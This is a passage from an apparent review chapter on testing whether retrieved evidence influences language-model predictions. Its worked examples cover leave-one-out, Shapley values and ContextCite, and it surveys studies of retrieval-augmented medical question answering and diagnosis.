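*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definitions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It is a benchmark of seven English-language tasks in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Its explanations consist of words from the input text, so "r only" means that the classifier receives only those words. A researcher testing a retrieval system would normally keep the patient's note as well, because it describes the patient to be diagnosed. The sufficiency test then needs a comparison with the note alone, because if the note alone gives a probability of 0.80 and the full input gives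 0.82, even an irrelevant snippet will appear sufficient.

Some explanation methods give every word a score instead of selecting a passage. For these, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the falls in probability:

(1 / (|B| + 1)) Σₖ [p(y given x) − p(y given x without rₖ)]

Here *B* is the set of cut-offs, *r*ₖ contains the highest-scoring words up to cut-off *k*, and *r*₀ is empty. The baseline is the same average computed with words in random order. On a fact-checking task, removing the words with the highest attention weights lowered the probability by 0.037, hardly more than the 0.034 for random words. Removing the words chosen by LIME, a method that itself works by altering the input many times, lowered it by 0.212. The small effect for attention is a further reason for caution about RAD's guideline recall, which relies on attention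 weights.

Researchers still report both scores for trained classifiers, including those that assign diagnosis codes. For language models that write free text, they often compute a similar difference using the log-probability of the whole answer. DeYoung and colleagues offered the scores as a starting point and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question.

Besides deleting a snippet, a researcher can replace it with an irrelevant one, which keeps the number of snippets the same, or make a counterfactual edit. *RAG-Stress* (2026) uses such edits with general-knowledge questions. It takes a passage that supports the correct answer and changes the one assertion that states that answer, so that the passage supports a chosen wrong answer. The model also answers each question without documents, so researchers can select the questions it already answers correctly and test whether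 the edited passage changes those answers.

### A worked example with redundant evidence

In another invented case, a man's admission note describes breathlessness and swollen ankles. The system retrieves three snippets:

- **A**, a cardiology letter: "Echocardiogram: ejection fraction 35%." (The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and 35% is low.)
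- **B**, a discharge summary that repeats the same result.
- **C**, a guideline passage stating that breathlessness with an ejection fraction of 40% or less points to heart failure.

The model predicts heart failure with a probability of 0.82 and cites A and B. A researcher then runs it with every possible combination of snippets, always keeping the note:

| Snippets in the input | Probability of heart failure |
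|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| A | 0.64 |
| B | 0.65 |
| C | 0.45 |
| A and B | 0.66 |
| A and C | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.81 |
| A, B and C | 0.82 |

The leave-one-out effects are 0.82 − 0.81 = 0.01 for A, 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02 for B and 0.82 − 0.66 = 0.16 for C. Taken alone, these effects would suggest that the two cited snippets hardly mattered and that the uncited guideline drove the prediction.

But removing A and B together lowers the probability by 0.37, to 0.45. If the system reports a disease whenever its probability exceeds 0.5, it no longer reports heart failure. Each snippet seemed unimportant only because the other was still there. Comprehensiveness reflects this joint effect because the system happened to cite both copies. If it had cited only A, comprehensiveness would have been 0.01.

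The guideline, by contrast, has a larger effect when the echocardiogram result is also in the input. On its own, it raises the probability by only 0.05, since a rule about low ejection fractions is of little use without a measurement. Once A or B supplies the measurement, the guideline adds 0.16. *MaxShapley* (2025), a paper on crediting the sources of AI search answers, describes sources with overlapping information as competing and sources with complementary information as cooperating. A snippet's effect therefore depends on what else is in the input, and no single removal can measure it for all cases.

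### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, deals with this by averaging. Imagine adding the snippets to the note one at a time and crediting each with the change in probability when it arrives. Three snippets can arrive in six different orders:

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
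|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| A, C, B | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| B, A, C | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B, C, A | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C, A, B | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| C, B, A | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.143** | **0.153** | **0.123** |

In the first row, for example, adding A first raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.64, so A's contribution is 0.24. C is by far the most important of the three snippets by leave-one-out, but the least important by Shapley value.

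For *k* snippets, the same average can be written without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (k − |T| − 1)! / k! ] × [ p(T and i) − p(T) ]

The sum runs over every set *T* of snippets that does not contain snippet *i*. Here p(T) is the probability of the diagnosis given the note and the snippets in *T*, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the snippets in which exactly the snippets in *T* come before *i*.

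*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The values add up to the total effect (here 0.42, the difference between 0.82 and 0.40), snippets that contribute equally receive equal values, a snippet that never changes anything receives zero, and values for several queries can be added together. Calculating the values exactly requires a run for every combination of snippets. Three snippets have 8 combinations, but twenty have more than a million, so researchers usually estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

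*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley values to retrieved documents, with a separate value for each piece of the generated answer. However, not every method named after Shapley values runs a removal test. *MaxShapley* uses a language model to split a finished answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point, then divides those ratings among the sources. The resulting values measure citation correctness, not how much each source influenced the answer.

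Even a causal Shapley value, such as the 0.143 for A, does not predict the effect of removing A, which is a fall of 0.01, or of removing the echocardiogram result altogether, which is a fall of 0.37. The value also depends on the number of copies. If ten letters in the hospital's records repeated the result, they would share the credit, and each might rank below the guideline. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) added partial or near-duplicate copies of retrieved passages to prompts and found that methods based on the effect of single passages break down when such copies are present. A researcher who knows which snippets repeat each other can avoid the problem by treating them as one unit. The echocardiogram result as a whole then has a Shapley value of 0.315, compared with 0.105 for the guideline.

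### Removing, replacing and duplicating passages

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) carried out such interventions on a question-answering system. They used general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, so the results are not about diagnosis. For each question, a keyword search supplied five passages, and the model gave an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of the passages it had used.

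For each question, the researchers chose a target passage, preferably one that the model reported using and that the dataset marked as supporting evidence. They then removed the target, replaced it with a non-supporting passage, or added a second copy of it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Condition | Qwen-3 8B (200 questions) | GPT-5.2 (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original five passages | 58.5 | 69 |
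| Target removed | 28.5 | 48 |
| Target replaced | 27.0 | 49 |
| Target duplicated | 58.5 | 67 |

Removing one passage lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.5 to 37.5). The model's accuracy was 58% with retrieval and 22% in a separate control without any passages, so the removed passage accounted for most of the benefit of retrieval. The researchers had picked that passage because it was likely to matter, so the effect of a typical passage would be smaller.

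The control shows that the passages help as a group. Jain and Vedam conclude from it that the losses come from missing evidence rather than a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt. To rule out general sensitivity, they also needed to remove an irrelevant passage of similar length and show that little changed.

The instructions may have enlarged the effect as well. The prompt included an instruction to answer using only the provided context. In one example, the model correctly gave a county's population as 9,984, then answered "Unknown" with zero confidence after the removal. A model that follows instructions would give this answer even if it could produce the figure from parametric knowledge. A diagnostic system with the same instruction could appear to depend on its snippets for diagnoses that it would make from parametric knowledge if the instruction were absent.

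The researchers also measured how much the system's visible behaviour changed, even when the answer stayed the same:

D = 0.5 × d(E, E′) + 0.3 × [1 if the answer changed, otherwise 0] + 0.2 × |c − c′|

*E* and *E′* are the sets of passages that the model reported using before and after the intervention, and *c* and *c′* are its reported confidence. The distance *d* is one minus the share of passages common to both sets. *D* averaged 0.632 after removal for the smaller model, but much of this is inevitable because a model can't report using a removed passage. The result for duplication is more informative. *D* was 0.074 even though accuracy did not change, so an extra copy with no new information somewhat altered which passages the model reported using, or its reported confidence.

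Finally, Jain and Vedam examined 51 questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct answer. On average, removing one supporting passage lowered the score by 0.205, removing the other by 0.186, and removing both by 0.493.

These averages make redundancy look more common than it was. In about 80% of the questions, removing both supports did no more harm than removing the more important one, and the average extra harm was only 0.046. The averages for single removals are low largely because they include questions where the removed passage wasn't the important one. But in seven of the 51 questions, removing either passage alone didn't change the answer and removing both made it wrong, so a leave-one-out test would have missed the influence of both. Either passage was enough in these cases, which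 makes the pair redundant, like the two copies of the echocardiogram result, although Jain and Vedam call such passages complementary.

### When a patient's record repeats itself

Clinical records are especially prone to this problem because doctors restate the main complaint in the history, copy test results into later letters and summarise everything at discharge. Jia, Jia and colleagues (2025) encountered it in *ICA-RAG* while building a system that predicts diagnoses from Chinese electronic medical records. The system decides whether a record contains enough information for a diagnosis or it should search a medical knowledge base first.

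To train the part that decides, the researchers used a removal test to label how important each sentence was. A language model first diagnosed the patient from the full record. If its diagnosis matched the doctor's, they removed one sentence at a time and ran the model again. They labeled a sentence A (critical) if the diagnosis became wrong without it, and C (unimportant) if the diagnosis stayed correct. If the first diagnosis was wrong, they instead used each sentence as a search query, and labeled it B if the search found documents about the correct disease and C if it didn't.

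A smaller classifier learned to predict these labels for new records. The system combines the predicted labels into a score for the whole record:

I = (1 / (αn)) × (α × number of A + β × number of B + γ × number of C)

Here *n* is the number of sentences, and α, β and γ are the weights of the three labels. If the score is high, the language model diagnoses the patient without a search. Otherwise, the system searches, using only the A and B sentences as queries.

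Jia and colleagues acknowledge that repetition can make the labels wrong. If a record mentions a breast lump in both the chief complaint and the history, the model can still reach the right diagnosis after either sentence is removed. Both sentences then receive a C, although the lump may be the most important finding in the record. A classifier trained on such labels could give too little weight to findings that doctors considered important enough to repeat, and the search queries would then omit them. The researchers recommend checking and correcting the labels by hand. Another remedy would be to remove every mention of a finding at once.

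A second weakness is that the labels record only whether the diagnosis stayed correct. A sentence that raised the probability of the right diagnosis from 0.55 to 0.95 would get the same label, C, as a remark about the patient's normal appetite.

They were still useful for the system's purpose. In the largest table of component results, which covers one of three datasets, the system's F1 was 50.88, compared with 48.07 when it searched for every patient.

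### Removing random subsets

Another approach is to remove many snippets at once, at random, and work out afterwards which ones made the difference. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed the best-known version for language models. It has four steps:

1. Divide the retrieved text into pieces, usually sentences.
2. Draw random subsets in which each piece has an even chance of being kept.
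3. For each subset, compute the probability *p* that the model would produce its original answer, and convert it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model, b + Σ wᵢvᵢ, that predicts the log-odds from the pieces present, where *v*ᵢ is 1 if piece *i* is present and 0 if it is not. The weight *w*ᵢ is the score of piece *i*.

The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero, which suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. If *k* of *d* sentences matter, the number of subsets required grows roughly with *k* log *d*, so long documents need few extra runs. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs.

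Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on questions about Wikipedia articles and on news summaries, using two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 subsets, it identified influential sentences at least as well as leave-one-out, attention weights and semantic similarity, which is the type of score an ordinary retrieval trace contains. The same kind of linear fit produces Shapley values if the subsets are weighted in a particular way. ContextCite weights all subsets equally, and in their tests this found more influential sentences.

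A linear model assumes that each piece has the same effect regardless of the others, and redundant evidence violates this assumption. In the heart failure example, an ordinary linear fit to the eight probabilities gives weights of about 0.153 for A, 0.163 for B and 0.133 for C. It predicts a probability of 0.725 without A, where the true value is 0.81, and 0.56 without both A and B, where the true value is 0.45. It therefore exaggerates the effect of losing one copy and understates the effect of losing both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest checking the linear model's predictions on a few held-out subsets before trusting its scores.

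The scores can also be unstable. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) applied ContextCite to questions about long visual documents, first with 64 subsets and then with 128. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only 0.46, where 1 means identical order. A clinician shown the three most influential passages from each run could see two rather different lists. *Tokengeist* (2026) used 64 subsets on conversations with a median of 77 sentences and notes that so few subsets cannot determine all the weights. The result then depends on the assumption that most sentences have no influence.

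Other successors try to reduce the computation that leave-one-out requires. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates it by reusing earlier computations, testing large blocks of text before single sentences, and using a smaller model in place of the original. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out effects at once, with a mathematical guarantee that holds if the model is sufficiently stable. These methods could make routine testing practical, but because they approximate leave-one-out, they will still give the two echocardiogram snippets values close to zero.

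### Choices that change the result

A researcher can delete a snippet from the prompt or delete its document from the searchable collection. Changing only the prompt measures the effect of the text the model read. If the document is deleted, the search runs again and the next snippet takes its place. That snippet might come from another guideline with the same advice, in which case the prediction would hardly change. A hospital can use this second test to check whether its system depends on a particular document, but the test reveals little about how the model used the original snippet. Measuring that requires keeping the search results fixed. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (2026) does this and changes only which of the retrieved passages reach the language model.

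Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a passage mentions John, then Charlie, and then says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. The misreading could be more serious in a family history such as "Her mother has heart failure. She takes furosemide daily." If the researcher deletes the first sentence, the patient herself appears to be taking a drug for heart failure, and the predicted probability may rise because of this false implication. Removing whole snippets reduces this risk, but an encoder trained on five abstracts at a time may still react to receiving four, and renumbering the remaining snippets can change which numbers a language model cites. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026), a study of AI search, avoids the numbering problem by keeping each document's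 identifier fixed.

That study also keeps the original response fixed and measures how much less likely it becomes when a document is missing, as ContextCite does. This takes less computation than generating a new response, but it can miss indirect influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so removing the source of the birth year barely affects the probability of the age. A diagnostic model might likewise write "The ejection fraction is low" before it names heart failure. If the researcher keeps that sentence, the diagnosis will seem independent of the echocardiogram snippets. One solution is to trace the influence in stages, from the diagnosis to the earlier sentence and from there to its source. *Tokengeist* did this for conversations with AI agents, and for one model the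 share of true sources it found with ContextCite rose from 41.6% to 85.7%.

The size of an effect also depends on whether it is measured in probability or log-odds. A fall from 0.99 to 0.89 and a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 are both 0.10 in probability, but in log-odds the first is about 2.5 and the second about 0.4. Log-odds make changes near certainty easier to detect, while probabilities are closer to what a clinician sees. The choice can also change how snippets rank. In log-odds, the Shapley values in the heart failure example are 0.62 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.63 for C, so the guideline moves ahead of the cardiology letter. Converting effects into shares of a total hides their size. Leave-one-out effects of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.16 give C a share of 84%, but effects one hundred times smaller would give it the same share, even though none of the snippets would then matter.

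A removal test also needs a control in which the researcher removes other text of about the same length. In *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026), removing the supporting passages lowered a language model's F1 on HotpotQA from 0.780 to 0.244, whereas removing irrelevant passages of matching length raised it by 0.006. The loss therefore came from the missing evidence, not the shorter prompt. In a medical system, the control passages should also cover a similar topic to the target passage, because a passage about knee surgery would be a weak control for a guideline on heart failure. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* matches its control passages on relevance, search rank and length.

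Language models that choose their words at random add noise. Suppose a model gives no probabilities but names heart failure in 82% of runs with the guideline and 66% without it. With 20 runs of each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 27 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real effect of 16 points. With 200 runs of each, the margin is about 8 points. Reducing the margin to one point, the size of the cardiology letter's effect, would take more than 11,000 runs of each version. Running the unchanged prompt several times gives a direct estimate of this noise, which any removal effect should clearly exceed.

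### Interpreting positive and null results

If removing a snippet changes the prediction by more than noise and by more than removing similar text does, the snippet influenced this prediction, given the rest of the input. That influence meets the causal condition for a faithful citation. The test does not show that the model responded to the claim a clinician would read in the snippet, because the disease name alone may have been enough to affect the prediction.

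A counterfactual edit can distinguish between these explanations. The researcher could change the ejection fraction from 35% to 60%, which is normal, in both A and B. If the probability falls sharply, the model responded to the measurement. If it stays at 0.82, the presence of an echocardiogram report may have been enough to produce the high probability. Editing only one copy would make the snippets contradict each other, and the test would then measure how the model resolves conflicts.

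A null result, where removing a snippet leaves the model's output unchanged, is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the snippet, or another snippet may have supplied the same information, which removing both together can reveal. The model may also have read the information in the snippet originally, but used the note or its parametric knowledge instead once the snippet was removed.

Some evidence suggests that this last possibility is common. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to estimate whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the text in its prompt. When either source would have been enough, the probes attributed 87.1% of answers to the text. When the text was irrelevant, they attributed 92% to memory, so they were not just detecting that a passage was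 present. They became less accurate when the correct answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage, which suggests that they rely partly on matching words. The questions concerned general knowledge, and results for diagnoses may differ.

If the finding carries over, a model could use a familiar rule from a guideline passage and still make the same diagnosis without it. So if removing the passage doesn't change the diagnosis, a clinician can be told that the prediction did not need the passage, but not that the model never used it or that the citation was a post-rationalisation. Editing the guideline may also help, since a model that follows the altered rule must have processed it. But a model that keeps its original diagnosis may also have processed the altered rule, and not followed it because it contradicts what the model learned in training.

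## Does retrieved knowledge change medical predictions at all?

The simplest removal test deletes all the retrieved text and gives the model the same question again. This test can't show which passage affected the answer, but overlap between passages doesn't distort the result. The gains of BEEP and RAD came from roughly this kind of comparison, each on one system. Later studies test many more models, but mostly on exam questions rather than patients' notes.

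### Five models, ten datasets and four libraries

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, giving five language models questions from ten medical datasets. Half of the datasets contain questions from the public, such as questions about medication, and the rest contain expert questions, including three sets of multiple-choice exam questions. None of the tasks is diagnosis from a patient's record, although the MedQA exam set consists of short patient descriptions.

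Each model answered without retrieval and then with the top five documents from each combination of four search methods and four collections. The two professional collections were 16.2 million PubMed abstracts and excerpts from 18 medical textbooks. The two from websites for the public were Yahoo Answers, where anyone can reply, and HealthCareMagic, where physicians answer patients.

The seven datasets with open-ended questions were scored mainly by ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, from 0 to 100. No collection raised the average score across these datasets by more than 1.18 points. The only large improvement was on BioASQ, a set of expert questions based on PubMed articles, where PubMed abstracts, which were likely to contain the answers, raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's score from 21.65 to 27.43. On the other six datasets, the score usually changed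 by less than one point and often fell.

On the multiple-choice questions, retrieval lowered accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons:

| Model | No retrieval | PubMed | Textbooks | HealthCareMagic | Yahoo Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 81.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 86.4 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 82.3 | 86.5 |
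| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 84.0 |

The model mattered more than the search method or collection, and lay sources did about as well as expert ones in most settings. Nourbakhsh and colleagues say that retrieval typically changes scores by no more than one or two points. That is fair for the open-ended questions but understates the effect in this table, where Mistral-7B loses three to seven points.

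The averages also hide a large difference between document collections. On MedQA alone, LLaMA-3.1-70B scored 89.1% without retrieval, 91.7% with Yahoo Answers and 80.5% with HealthCareMagic. A model that ignored its documents could hardly show an 11-point gap between two collections on more than 1,200 questions. The retrieved text therefore affected its answers, but we can't tell from the scores whether the cause was the medical content or only the style and length of the documents.

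Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the models make poor use of good evidence, while acknowledging that they did not measure use directly. To examine this, they selected 100 yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research for which a language model judged that every search method had found enough information to answer. They then mixed 20 unrelated documents into the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with one of the search methods, a standard keyword search:

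| Model | No retrieval | Relevant results | Relevant results and 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 41 | 58 | 30 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 41 | 66 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 51 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 | 35 | 25 |

The two Qwen models did not benefit from relevant documents, which fits the suspicion that models use retrieved documents poorly. But the larger LLaMA model gained 25 points from relevant documents and lost 40 from the unrelated ones. If a search returns good documents for some questions and poor ones for others, these gains and losses could offset each other, leaving an average change close to zero even when the model responds strongly to both.

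### Newer models and real patients

All five of these models date from 2024. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, and its revised version includes some from 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. The models answered 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks, with and without the top 32 passages retrieved from PubMed articles, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. This conventional retrieval lowered accuracy for six of the nine models. GPT-5.4, the most accurate, fell from 82.5% to 79.9%.

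The loss was larger on 1,278 case reports from the JAMA medical journals, each asking for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. GPT-5.4's score on these fell from 85.4% to 80.4%, so the problem evidently persists in better models.

Kim and colleagues then improved the retrieval in two ways. The model first answered without any passages, and its reasoning and answer became the search query. A filter trained on expert judgments then discarded passages that seemed irrelevant. All nine models did better with this retrieval than with the conventional kind. Seven also did better than they had without any passages, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B still did about a point worse.

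The improved query contains the model's first diagnosis, so the retrieved passages partly depend on that diagnosis, as they do in systems that search after predicting. This is a drawback if the passages are read as an explanation. In one child's case, the first answer favoured parvovirus B19 infection, and the search returned evidence about this virus but none about the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis (a bacterial infection spread by ticks).

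The study also included a real diagnostic task, in which Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B listed possible diagnoses from the notes of 2,019 dermatology consultations, cut off before the dermatologist's assessment. The smaller model's first diagnosis matched the record 8.2 percentage points more often with conventional retrieval than without retrieval, and 10.5 points more often with enhanced retrieval. The larger model showed no clear gain from conventional retrieval but gained 5.3 points from enhanced retrieval. Retrieval can therefore improve diagnoses from clinical text, at least for models with room to improve. The researchers could not test GPT-5.4 on this task because the records had to stay within the hospital's approved computing systems.

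Results for the same model can even conflict. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that retrieval lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MedMCQA exam questions by five to seven points, while Kim and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by nine. Without retrieval, the model's accuracy was 80.8% in the first study and 52.8% in the second. The studies used different prompts and question samples, and such choices evidently affect accuracy more than retrieval does.

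### How many answers changed?

Retrieval can change many diagnoses with little effect on accuracy. If it turns ten wrong diagnoses into right ones and ten right ones into wrong ones, accuracy stays the same even though 20 patients have a different diagnosis. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't affect accuracy either.

Kim and colleagues give the net changes, but their confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of the number of answers behind them. They compared the same cases with and without retrieval. If no case had changed, the difference would be exactly zero in every resampling of the data and the interval would have no width. The more cases that change in either direction, the wider it becomes. With *n* cases, a net change *d* and a standard error SE (the width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92), the share of cases that switched between right and wrong is approximately

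share = n × SE² + d²

For Llama-3.1-70B on the dermatology records, enhanced retrieval raised accuracy by 5.3 points, with an interval from 3.2 to 7.3. That interval implies a standard error of about 1.046 points. The share of the 2,019 patients who gained or lost a correct first diagnosis is therefore 2,019 × 0.01046² + 0.053², or about 22%. Roughly 14% gained one and 8% lost one.

The same calculation, adjusted because the study weighted each benchmark and each medical specialty equally, gives these estimates for conventional retrieval:

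| Model | Exam questions: net change (points) | Exam questions: share that switched | JAMA cases: net change (points) | JAMA cases: share that switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | 26% | −0.3 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | 17% | −0.7 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | 10% | −2.2 | 17% |

The smaller Llama model's accuracy on the JAMA cases barely changed, but almost a third of its answers switched between right and wrong. For GPT-5.4 on the exam questions, an estimated 10% or so of answers switched, and accuracy fell by a net 2.6 points.

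The comparison has no control with irrelevant passages of the same length, so the much longer prompt, rather than its medical content, may have caused some of these switches.

A smaller result partly avoids this difficulty because it compares two sets of passages. On 45 of the JAMA cases, Llama-3.1-8B answered 29 correctly with conventional retrieval and 32 with enhanced retrieval. The researchers' exact test gives a P value of 0.58. With a net gain of three, that value is possible only if eight answers improved and five got worse. So 13 of the 45 answers switched between correct and incorrect when the model received different passages with the same case. Random variation between runs could account for some of these switches.

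### What the search found, and what the models did with it

To find out why retrieval helps some answers and harms others, Kim and colleagues asked 18 medical experts to examine each step. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from patients and 100 exam-style questions, with and without the top 16 passages. The researchers had a list of the facts that an adequate answer to each question must contain, 1,924 in all. A passage counted as relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one of these facts. The experts made 80,482 judgments.

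The search was the first weak point. Only 21.8% of the passages it retrieved were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. The share of relevant passages was lower for exam-style questions, which describe patients, than for questions from patients themselves (15.5% against 28.1%). One reason is that the search ranks passages by their similarity to the question, whereas a diagnosis often depends on a distinguishing fact that the question doesn't mention. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B used some of this material in its answer.

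The models then chose poorly among the passages. About 41.3% of the passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it cited just under half of the relevant ones available. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 43.0% and 27.4%. The researchers point out that these figures measure which passages the models cited, not which ones influenced their answers.

The answers became slightly worse overall. The share of GPT-4o's answers without a factual error fell from 68% to 62%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 39.5% to 38.5%. Both models also left out more of the required facts. But the effect depended on whether the passages contained the fact in question. The table gives the percentage of required facts that appeared in the answers, with half credit for partial coverage:

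| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B without retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7 | 66.8 | 51.9 | 57.1 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 50.7 |
| Not retrieved | 58.1 | 56.4 | 46.7 | 39.4 |

In the bottom row, Llama-3.1-8B could supply 46.7% of the facts from parametric knowledge, but only 39.4% once it had passages that didn't mention them. The passages seem to have drawn its answers towards their own subject matter and away from things it would otherwise have said. Citations don't record this influence because they point only to what a passage added.

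The first two rows are harder to interpret, because some of the citations may be post-rationalisations.

### Inserting the right document, or the wrong one

Real searches mix good and bad passages. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, separated them by choosing the documents themselves. They took 2,206 MedMCQA questions that come with a written explanation of the correct answer and inserted this explanation into the prompt, either alone or with two unrelated documents. In a further condition, they inserted three unrelated documents. They then compared the probabilities that nine models gave to the four answer options. The table shows the accuracy of five of them when the documents stood between the question and the options:

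| Model | No document | Explanation | Explanation and two unrelated | Three unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.5 | 93.2 | 89.6 | 44.7 |
| Phi-3.5 | 51.5 | 88.5 | 85.9 | 39.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.3 | 75.6 | 69.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.0 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 |

The right document raised the first three models' scores by more than 30 points, far more than any ordinary search did. However, this document was an explanation written for the exact question, which is far better than anything a search is likely to find. The comparison with unrelated documents shows that these models responded to the content and not just to the presence of extra text.

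Llama-3.1-70B shows why such a control is necessary. Its accuracy fell by 38 points when it received any document, even the correct explanation. In a simple removal test, the document would appear to have a large effect, although its content made no difference. On a second set of questions, the model's accuracy was exactly 55.2% in all six conditions that placed documents after the question, as expected if it always chose the same option. The set-up is probably the cause, because the same model answered more than 80% of exam questions correctly with five documents in experiments by Nourbakhsh and colleagues.

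Retrieved documents can also change a model's confidence. When Qwen2.5-72B was right, it gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.69 without a document, 0.86 with the explanation and 0.68 with unrelated documents. This is how a system should respond. Ozaki and colleagues say Phi-3.5 responds the same way, but their figures contradict this. With three unrelated documents, its accuracy fell by 12 points, while the average probability it gave to its wrong answers rose from 0.51 to 0.80. A clinician would see a more confident prediction supported by three sources, but the prediction would be wrong more often.

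### How many of a patient's own words?

These experiments all concern external knowledge. *Words Are the Voice of the Mind* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an unusual kind of record evidence, people's own social media posts. Its system estimates how each person would fill in a 21-item depression questionnaire, with each item scored from 0 to 3. For each item, it retrieves the person's most relevant posts, and a language model then chooses the score.

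Xu and colleagues varied the number of posts per item from 10 to 40 and got the best result on every measure with 25. With 25 posts, the system matched the person's own score on 42.0% of items, compared with 39.2% to 39.9% for the other numbers of posts. It put 40% of people in the right severity category (minimal, mild, moderate or severe), compared with 29% to 34%. They suggest that fewer posts leave out evidence and more posts add noise.

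The figures only partly support this explanation. It implies that results should rise towards a depth of 25 and fall after it, but they are almost flat except for a peak at 25. The percentages are consistent with a test group of about 70 people, so the lead over the next-best depth amounts to about four people. The main experiments also used a depth of 25, on the same data.

More importantly, the experiment never tested the model without any posts. The model also receives a summary of the person's mental tendencies and habits, which a separate step produces from their whole posting history. That summary alone might produce much the same scores. When the researchers removed it and kept the posts, the match on single items fell from 42.0% to 38.6%, a bigger drop than any change in the number of posts caused.

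### When the evidence is false

Altering the evidence can reveal influence that deletion misses. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, did this with questions about treatments. They began with 203 questions that experts had answered from clinical trials, such as whether a drug leads to a higher, lower or similar cure rate than a placebo. They then replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with one of four substitutes:

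- an invented word, such as "blirbex";
- a real treatment for some other condition;
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball;
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas.

This produced 809 altered records. Nine models answered with and without the trial reports, and "uncertain" was always an available answer.

Without the reports, the models often answered "uncertain" about the substitute treatments. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported, even when the substitute was a bowling ball. Instructing the models to be sceptical helped only a little. Even with that instruction, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher for the substitutes than for the real treatments. Larger models were no more cautious than small ones, and a model with extra medical training was no more cautious either.

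The invented words give the cleanest evidence that the text influences answers. No model can have learned what blirbex does, so if its answer agrees with the trials only after it has read them, the trials must be the reason. The poisons show that the text can also override what a model does know. In up to 80% of answers about them, the written reasoning contained no sign that anything was wrong.

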